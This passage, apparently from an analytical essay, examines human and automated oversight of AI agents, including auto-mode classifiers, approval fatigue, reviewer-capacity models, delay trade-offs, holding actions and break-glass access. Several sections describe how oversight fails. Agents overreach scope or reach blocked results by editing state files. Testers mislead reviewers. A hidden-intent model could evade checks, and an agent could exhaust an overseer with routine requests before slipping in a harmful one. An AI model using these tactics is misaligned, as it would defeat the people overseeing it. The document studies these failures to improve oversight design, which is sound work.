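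A plan suits human review better than a command does. It comes before the work instead of interrupting it every few minutes, it is mostly in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. Developers in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task, picks an unsuitable approach or changes more than they asked. A plan can reveal all of these problems, and the user can judge it against their own intentions better than any automated check can. In usage records cited in the survey paper, experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved their attention from individual permissions to the direction of the work.

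This is a reason to keep people involved by asking them about plans. But approving a plan isn't enough of a check on its own. Someone might accept "free up disk space by removing unused databases" and never learn that the agent counted "orders_copy" as unused.

### What the check reads and what it blocks

Auto mode sorts actions before its second model, the classifier, reviews any. According to Anthropic's documentation, it applies the user's rules first, which settle some actions immediately. Most read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder then go ahead without review. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.

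In the design that Anthropic published in March, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removed the results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Including both also made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

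The strongest argument for an automated check against manipulative messages is that software can remove the manipulative text before the classifier receives the request. It would remove the countdown in the "orders_copy" request and the threat to the approver's job, leaving the classifier only the deletion command and what the user had asked for.

The default rules block actions such as sending sensitive data outside the company, deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk and destroying files that existed before the session. In one case at Anthropic, the check stopped an agent from assigning a role with full administrative control when someone had asked for read-only access to billing.

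Consent has to be specific. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because the user must also name the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. Another rule is meant to stop the agent from deleting a lasting resource, such as a database, unless the agent created it in the session or the user named it. If the user had said only "free up space", the check should block the deletion of "orders_copy". If the user had written "delete orders_copy", the check would probably allow it, even though the billing program connected to the database at 13:52. The classifier never reads the connection log because it is a command result, and the filter that removes the agent's rhetoric also removes command results, including facts that might have saved the data.

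The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons through whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured the trade-off in March:

| Version | Harmless real actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

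For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage reduces needless blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent to the action. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" does not give permission to overwrite a project's history.

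OpenAI's reviewer has a similar job but covers only actions that leave Codex's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in tests on invented cases, it stopped 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions. They warn that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that it can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could send requests that look harmless.

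### When the check hands the decision back

When an automated check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task without asking a person. Codex finds one in more than half of cases. Claude Code asks the user only after repeated blocks. If the user approves the pending action, auto mode resumes and the agent works unattended again.

By the time a session stops and needs the user's judgment, the user may have been doing something else for an hour. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro describes running three or four sessions at once and looking in when needed. When one stops, the engineer has to remember the task, work out what the agent has already tried, and judge an action that the automated check has refused. This is the irony of automation that Bainbridge described, in which the person is left with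 the hardest cases and the least practice at handling them.

They also have to stop approving blocked actions by default, a habit that is reasonable for ordinary requests but reckless for these. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. At the error rates Anthropic reported in March, the check would block about 0.8 dangerous actions and 4 harmless ones in every thousand, so about one blocked action in six would be dangerous. That is far above the risk of about 1% at which approving a serious deletion stops making sense.

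Yan's experiment shows what can happen when people don't make that switch. For a second group of 44 people, a model reviewed the 18 actions, let 8 through and passed the other 10 to the participant. Those 10 included all 7 actions that went beyond the task, but participants still approved those actions 46% of the time. People who judged all 18 actions approved the same actions 40% of the time, so the second group answered fewer prompts but was no better protected. The prompts described the actions in the same words for both groups, so participants had no sign that these requests deserved more suspicion.

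Some of the 7 actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 84% of this group approved. But 36% approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, and 30% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

Unlike a prompt for approval, a check that blocks an action automatically doesn't depend on the overseer's attention. Designers of approval software should therefore keep a blocked action blocked unless the overseer overrides the check, and should show the overseer why it was blocked. In most sessions, Claude Code gives the agent only the name of the rule it broke. A person deciding whether to override that rule needs more information, such as what the action targets, whose consent is missing and what evidence would settle whether to allow it.

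Yan's study used a third group to test whether people would settle such decisions in advance. Each of the 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When those requests arrived, they approved 67% of the ones that went beyond the task. An "ask" rule offers protection only if the person pays attention when the request arrives. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable.

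### Attention as a limited supply

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns habituation into a model of how many requests a company should send to a person. A guard scores each action for risk, lets the low scores through and escalates the rest. The reviewer's reliability, *r*, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action that reaches them. It depends on the load *l*, the number of requests reviewed so far:

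*r*(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*)).

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to the *C*th request, and each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With *C* = 25, reliability is 100% at the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. If the guard escalates too little, it lets them through itself. If it escalates too much, they reach a reviewer who has stopped reading. Turan ran the model on 125 actions chosen to be difficult and found the least harm somewhere in between:

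| Capacity *C* | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending fewer requests to the reviewer reduces the share of dangerous actions that get through from 57% to 42%.

Turan's study is a simulation with no human participants. It assumed that reliability falls with load, so it was bound to show that too many requests do harm. It is useful for working out what follows if that assumption is right. Anthropic's trial supports the assumption that reliability falls, but not the numbers Turan used. Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything at first and never catches less than 20%, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% when fresh.

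The model gives only limited support for escalating almost nothing to people. Its best policy still escalates at least 64% of actions, because the guard was poor at judging this difficult set and could only allow an action or escalate it. Auto mode can also block actions without using the reviewer's attention. A more accurate guard, or one that can block actions, should reduce the share that is best to escalate, though nobody has fitted the model to real reviewers to find out by how much.

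Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after only 50 routine actions. When it escalated 26%, the reviewer did not tire until about 100. An agent could therefore tire an overseer with routine requests, without using any alarming language.

### What Anthropic's evidence leaves open

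Anthropic designed the trial and sells the product, which saves users time when they stop answering prompts. Willison accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation that the check defends against planted instructions.

Some of Anthropic's other evidence is weaker than the trial. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for riskier work, the comparison could make it look worse than it is. A model also graded the sessions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against its recent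 models in auto mode. Without the automated check, the attacks succeeded against the same models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could show little about how much the check helps.

Work with the safety company Apollo Research is more informative because Anthropic never had access to some of the attacks. After Apollo reported what had got past the check, Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including those Anthropic hadn't seen.

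The testers also had nothing of their own to protect. They were in a test environment, knew that someone was evaluating them and may have assumed that no command could do real damage. A developer whose own database is at stake might check commands more carefully. The settings that real users choose suggest that many don't, but those settings don't show how often an owner would catch a plainly dangerous command.

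More important for an overseer under pressure, the trial measured inattention, not the effects of urgency. No participant faced a deadline, an outage or a message about their job. The trial doesn't show whether an alarming request would make a habituated reviewer more attentive or push them to approve faster. Anthropic also did not report testing auto mode with urgent wording, so any resistance to such wording has to be inferred from what the software removes.

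### Where the check itself fails

Outside researchers have found miss rates much higher than 11% by choosing harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode in April with 128 requests for routine work on software systems, where the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the scope or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. The check missed 81.0% of those that went too far (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

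One reason the automated check missed overreaching actions is that it never examined edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. In jobs to clean up old material, the check missed 92.9% of the overreaching actions.

Yet coverage explains only a small part of the gap between 81% and the 17% that Anthropic had reported. Among the 160 actions the check examined, it missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. It stopped about three in ten actions of either kind, so in these ambiguous cases its decisions gave almost no information about whether an action went too far.

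Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. Their requests concentrated on a weakness Anthropic had itself described, the classifier's difficulty judging whether the user's words cover a particular action. The August trial used clearly dangerous commands, the easiest kind for a classifier to recognise. Anthropic has since added rules and given the classifier more information, such as whether a project has unsaved work. Most edits in the working folder still skip the check.

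A check can also miss harm that the command doesn't reveal. In October, Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With no approval step, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with auto mode. In one case, auto mode approved a database update the user had requested, which also dropped three tables. The agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models, so the study tested auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic's customers use. Willison worries about a similar case, in which a project's instructions tell the agent to run a helper package that steals data.

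The proposed remedy, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It records what changed, and a model compares those changes with what the user asked for. If the model flags a discrepancy, the software restores the earlier state. Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper reduced harm in these tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper wrongly blocked 2.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

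The method is suited to damage that appears immediately and stays in the workspace. It can't reverse a payment, and it can miss a program that waits before doing harm. In a trial deletion of "orders_copy", the software would detect that the data was gone but might not detect that a billing program elsewhere was about to fail.

### What stays with people

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes, and its documentation warns against using auto mode in place of review on sensitive operations. Anthropic also acknowledged in its March article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. Yet by late November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except in organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, where they still started in Manual.

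The engineer at Nuro follows a version of this advice. He leaves most work to auto mode but switches back to manual approval when the agent's output will go to other teams. His colleagues also ban the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders, in their settings. These bans are safer than instructions in a conversation. The classifier enforces a request like "don't push", but the software may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation.

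A company that adopts this division has to decide in advance which actions count as high-stakes, because a user who is clicking through prompts is unlikely to notice a high-stakes one. It can write rules that force a prompt for those actions even in auto mode, but Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they received under their own "ask" rules. The review will probably work better if it resembles a plan, with the purpose, exact target and evidence on one page, and if the reviewer has set aside time for it.

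## What waiting costs when the emergency is real

A reviewer can set aside time only for a request that can wait. Sometimes a disk really is filling up or an intruder really is copying files, and refusing or delaying the request does harm. The three answers differ most over these cases. Supporters of fixed rules accept some losses in real emergencies in exchange for stopping false ones. Supporters of training want experienced overseers to be free to act at once. Supporters of automated checks would let software decide because it needs only seconds. Which of them is right in a given case depends mostly on how much harm the delay would do.

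### When to check first

An overseer who receives an urgent request can approve it at once or check it first. As before, *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, and *H* is the loss from approving a harmful request. Let *q* be the chance that a check reveals the harm, and *c* the loss from running the check itself. *D* now stands for the loss from delaying a harmless request during the check, which may be much less than the loss from refusing it.

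Approving at once has an expected loss of *pH*. Checking first costs *c* in every case, plus *D* if the request is harmless, plus *H* if it is harmful and the check misses it. That adds up to *c* + (1 − *p*)*D* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*, so the overseer should check first when

*pqH* > (1 − *p*)*D* + *c*.

The left side is the average harm the check prevents, and the right side is its cost. Suppose *p* is 0.02, *q* is 0.8, *H* is $1,000,000 and *c* is negligible. The check then prevents $16,000 of harm on average. If delay would cost $5,000, the right side is $4,900 and the overseer should check. If delay would cost $50,000, the right side is $49,000 and the overseer should approve at once, even though one such approval in fifty will lose a million dollars. The two sides are equal when *D*, the cost of delay, is about $16,300.

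*D* covers only the expected loss from the time the check takes. Missing the 14:30 backup might cost the shop $50,000, but reading the connection log for "orders_copy" takes perhaps two of the eleven minutes. If there is a 10% chance that the check will overrun the deadline, *D* is $5,000, and the overseer should check. Someone who has just read about a large loss and a countdown can easily overestimate *D* by counting the whole loss.

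A poor check justifies less delay. With *q* at 0.45, the rate for the plain prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the overseer in the example should wait only if *D* is below about $9,200. The rule also does not account for harmless requests that a check wrongly rejects. If 14% of harmless requests are refused, as with the best screen in that study, and each wrong refusal costs the full $50,000, the expected cost of checking rises from $4,900 to about $11,100. That is still below $16,000, but by a much smaller margin.

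*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea behind the rule to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966 on the value of information, which treats waiting as accepting delay in exchange for less uncertainty. Yet some current advice doesn't account for delay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says an agent should escalate when its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds its budget. An agent following that advice would behave the same way however much time it had.

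In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model delay as a penalty for each period that a task stays unfinished, with larger penalties for urgent tasks. Interrupting the person and getting the answer carry separate penalties. An agent can also carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, which reduces the penalty for waiting. But they assume that the person always answers correctly, which is a poor assumption for an overseer under pressure.

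*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that an AI agent should ask a human when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm of an error, exceeds the harm of asking. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. If an emergency makes asking twice as bad, that threshold falls to 50%, so the agent should ask less often when time is short. The eight models tested did not share a threshold. Two would act alone at an accuracy of about 54%, while four still preferred to ask at over 91%. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested. Newer models may do better. Training one small model to weigh the harms made its choices almost perfect, but only when it had a reliable figure for its accuracy.

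### What an overseer can infer from urgency

An urgent message is also evidence about *p*, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often honest agents send urgent messages. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful and that 80% of those are urgent. Out of 10,000 requests, 80 are both harmful and urgent. If 5% of the 9,900 honest requests are also urgent, that adds 495, so 80 of the 575 urgent requests are harmful, or 14%. If 40% of honest requests are urgent, 80 of 4,040 urgent requests are harmful, or 2%. The table adds two more cases, and all its rates are illustrative.

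| Harmful requests that are urgent | Honest requests that are urgent | Chance that an urgent request is harmful | Chance that a calm request is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 40% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 90% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 3% | 5% | 0.6% | 1% |

The difference between 14% and 2% can reverse the decision. At 2%, the overseer in the earlier example should approve at once if delay costs $50,000. At 14%, checking is worthwhile unless delay costs more than about $130,000. A company can therefore make urgent requests easier to judge by having its agents reserve urgent wording for real deadlines, ideally ones the software has confirmed.

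The third row is closer to conditions during an outage, when almost every honest request is urgent. The overseer then learns almost nothing from urgency and has to check something else, such as whether the disk monitor's readings match the agent's claim. The last row describes harmful agents that mostly avoid urgency, as the manipulative agents in the study by Sabour and colleagues did. In that case, an urgent request is slightly safer than average. Companies can count urgent honest requests in their logs, but most will have seen too few harmful requests to know which row applies to them.

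### Buying time with a holding action

A holding action is a reversible step that limits the damage while somebody checks, such as a bank's hold on a suspicious payment. For the full disk, an engineer could rent extra storage or send the 14:30 backup somewhere else. Suppose renting storage costs $2,000 and reduces the loss from delay from $50,000 to $3,000. The $2,000 belongs in *c*, because the company pays it whether or not the request is harmful. The expected cost of checking then falls from $49,000 to $4,940, well below the $16,000 of harm that checking prevents, so the overseer should rent the storage and read the log.

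This works only if people can undo the holding action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent responsible must already have the authority to restore it alone. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Taking a server off the network can often meet these conditions, but sending a customer an email can't, even if the sender later deletes it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes software built around a similar distinction. The software keeps reversible changes in a buffer until it has checked them, then commits them or rolls them back.

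Even an undo that works can do harm if it comes late. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a saved copy after someone else had edited it, they got the original file back but lost the other person's work. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that had since been added to it. A holding action should be short, because other people soon start building on whatever it changed.

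It is also hard to judge in advance which actions people can undo. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents use, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the drafts, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. Rehearsing the reversal is better evidence than a rating, and much better than the agent's claim that the action can be undone.

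### Petrov and the missile alarm

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) describes how the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, assessed the alarm. His crew's checks found no fault in the equipment or software, but the satellite pictures did not confirm a launch. Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system was not yet reliable. He correctly reported the alarm as false. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

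Petrov's case is the favourite example of people who want a capable person to make the final decision, and it shows what such a person can add. Petrov looked for independent evidence and used knowledge that the computer lacked. But one success proves little. He told TIME that he put the chances of a real attack at 50-50, and an officer who wrongly dismissed a real attack could have reasoned in much the same way.

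The popular story also overstates Petrov's role. Podvig concludes that the alarm had probably gone up the whole chain of command automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment, whereas the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* has him deciding not to pass it to his superiors. At least three layers of command were above his centre, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), and Podvig thinks they would probably have recognised the alarm as false without him.

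Even if Soviet leaders had believed the warning, they would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order but launched nothing. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In the terms used here, the preliminary command was a holding action. The Soviet Union could wait because it had built its forces so that enough missiles would survive a first strike. Planners had made *D* small years before Petrov's shift, and that probably protected the world more than his judgment did. A company does something similar when it keeps spare disk space, so that it never has only eleven minutes before a full disk ruins a backup.

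Podvig also describes a technical fault in the mid-1970s that sent an alert order to about thirty missile command centres. Only one obeyed. The others recognised the order as an error, partly because of a general distrust of unreliable equipment. The same distrust could have slowed the response to a real order.

### When a whole market has to stop

Stock exchanges have holding actions, such as trading pauses, that start without anyone having to decide. On 6 May 2010, futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in them for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and prices steadied, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter new orders. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash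 Crash* reports that an advisory committee agreed the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

Longer halts have a more mixed record. In March 2020, all US stock exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes on four days. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* reports that prices stabilised and trading became cheaper afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices swung more just after reopening but that people bought more of the hardest-hit stocks, and it concludes that the halts helped overall. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy cites the New York Stock Exchange's report that the market steadied near the 7% threshold on three of the four days. On the fourth, the market later fell by almost twice that percentage. Nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

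Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who see a halt coming rush to sell first and so trigger it. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which prices become far more volatile as they approach the threshold, and found support for this in market data. The MIT centre also saw prices fall faster as they neared the threshold in 2020. But *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality* reports that traders held back just before the 2020 halts, and in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, Clapham (2018) found that trading slowed as prices neared a threshold.

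China had the worst experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% move and a halt for the rest of the day after 7%. The market hit both limits on two days in the first week, and the authorities suspended the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market and only delayed price adjustment. Setting the second threshold so close to the first probably made things worse, since anyone who still wanted to sell when trading resumed had good reason to hurry before the market closed for the day.

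MIT Sloan reports that Hui Chen, an economist who helped develop the magnet model, asked whether the US market needed so many pauses during "a major fundamental shock". A pause helps most when the alarm is exaggerated and better information is coming, but it mainly postpones the loss when the bad news is true. The magnet effect could also appear inside a company. Staff who know that all deletions will stop at 18:00 may rush through a batch of approvals at 17:50.

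### Emergency access, reviewed afterwards

Software operators have another way to avoid delay. "Break-glass" access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, gives a person extra powers immediately and requires them to answer for their use later. Subnomic's *Break-glass*, the documentation for one such product, explains that an authorised user who is waiting for approval can get immediate access by clicking a button and typing a reason. The access lasts 15 minutes by default and can't be renewed. The software logs it and notifies every owner and administrator.

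Organisations differ on whether anyone should confirm the emergency first. Fordham University's *Emergency Access via Privileged Access Management Policy* requires the security team to confirm it before granting access, review everything done within 24 hours, and change the passwords immediately after use. This is safer than Subnomic's version but brings back some of the delay. For health records, *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) limits the damage by releasing only the records relevant to the emergency.

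Later review of break-glass access can deter an employee who knows they are misusing it. It does much less against manipulation, because an overseer who believes the agent's story expects the review to vindicate them. A review the next morning also can't restore a deleted database. Break-glass access is therefore safest when it unlocks holding actions. It could let the overseer add storage or redirect the backup for 15 minutes, but not delete the last copy of any data.

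The agent also must not be able to use the emergency override itself. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a design in which a human operator signs the override, software verifies the signature and checks that the emergency policy allows the action, and the agent never has access to the credentials. This design doesn't stop an agent from persuading a person to use the override. A company could reduce that risk by barring overrides for any action that an agent has requested and a rule has blocked. It should also count how often people use the override, because daily use would mean it has become the normal procedure.

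### Attacks faster than any person

Cyber defence is the hardest case for human approval. Security companies measure "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their first move to another part of the network. CrowdStrike put the 2025 average at 29 minutes (IT Security Guru's *AI Arms Race Shrinks Breakout Time to 29 Minutes*, 2026) and the fastest case at 27 seconds (IBTimes UK's *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?*). Another company, Unit 42, reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that attackers took 72 minutes to steal data in 2025, down from 285 the year before (BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*).

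Defenders who rely on people are often slower than that. An executive at ReliaQuest, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*, said that containing an attack takes four minutes on average with AI and 16 hours by hand. All these companies sell defences against fast attacks, so they have a reason to stress speed. The 16 hours presumably includes a lot of waiting that better staffing could reduce, but even a fully staffed team couldn't make a considered decision in 27 seconds.

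The cost of delay is harder to establish. IBM puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, which is $1,100 an hour if spread evenly over about 189 days. At that rate, a ten-minute check would cost about $180, and nobody would need to rush. But if an intruder takes the valuable data in the first 72 minutes, a short delay at the start could account for much of the loss, while an hour's delay three months later might cost almost nothing.

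The decision rule can still separate the responses that software should make alone from those that need a person. Suppose half of all alarms are false, a check would catch 90% of the false ones, and delay during a real attack would cost $20,000. These figures and those in the table are illustrative.

| Response | Loss if the alarm is false | Harm a check prevents on average | Expected cost of delay | Better choice |
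|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut one laptop off the network | $1,000 | $450 | $10,000 | Act, then check |
| Cut off a server that customers use | $100,000 | $45,000 | $10,000 | Check first |
| Cancel every employee's login | $1,000,000 | $450,000 | $10,000 | Check first |

In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose settling this beforehand with limits adapted from the rules on where and when self-driving cars may operate. An organisation lists which machines an agent may act on, at what times, around what data and with which responses. In their example, the agent may slow down traffic or isolate a single machine without asking, provided that the machine isn't part of live customer services. Actions on those services need two approvals, and the agent may never cancel logins across the whole organisation. The limits can widen in specified conditions. Strong signs of ransomware, together with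 recent proof that the systems reporting them are sound, could allow the agent to isolate a live server temporarily. In the table, that corresponds to a higher *D*. If delay would cost $200,000 instead of $20,000, the agent should isolate the server before seeking approval, but it should still not cancel the logins.

They also require evidence that the safeguards work. The organisation has to estimate, from records of past alerts, how likely a qualified person is to step in within the time allowed, because someone who usually responds in 20 minutes would usually be too late to stop an action that causes damage within one minute. If a rehearsed reversal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act alone until the organisation has tested it again.

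In one scenario from Kang and colleagues, a reversible response still does harm. An agent sees software renaming files in bulk on an important server, takes it for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming is part of an approved migration, and customers lose a service until staff restore the connection. The main mistake is that nobody had given the agent the schedule of planned changes. The researchers worked through the scenario on paper rather than testing it in a running security centre, so it can't show how often such errors would happen.

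Attackers can also learn what triggers an automatic response. If mass renaming of files makes the agent isolate a server, an intruder who can rename files can take the company's services offline one server at a time. The organisation could limit this damage by capping how many machines the agent may isolate in an hour and having a person decide on any more. In a fast-spreading real attack, however, the cap would leave some machines exposed while that person decided. The organisation has to set the cap beforehand by weighing the harm of a false shutdown against the harm of letting an attack spread.
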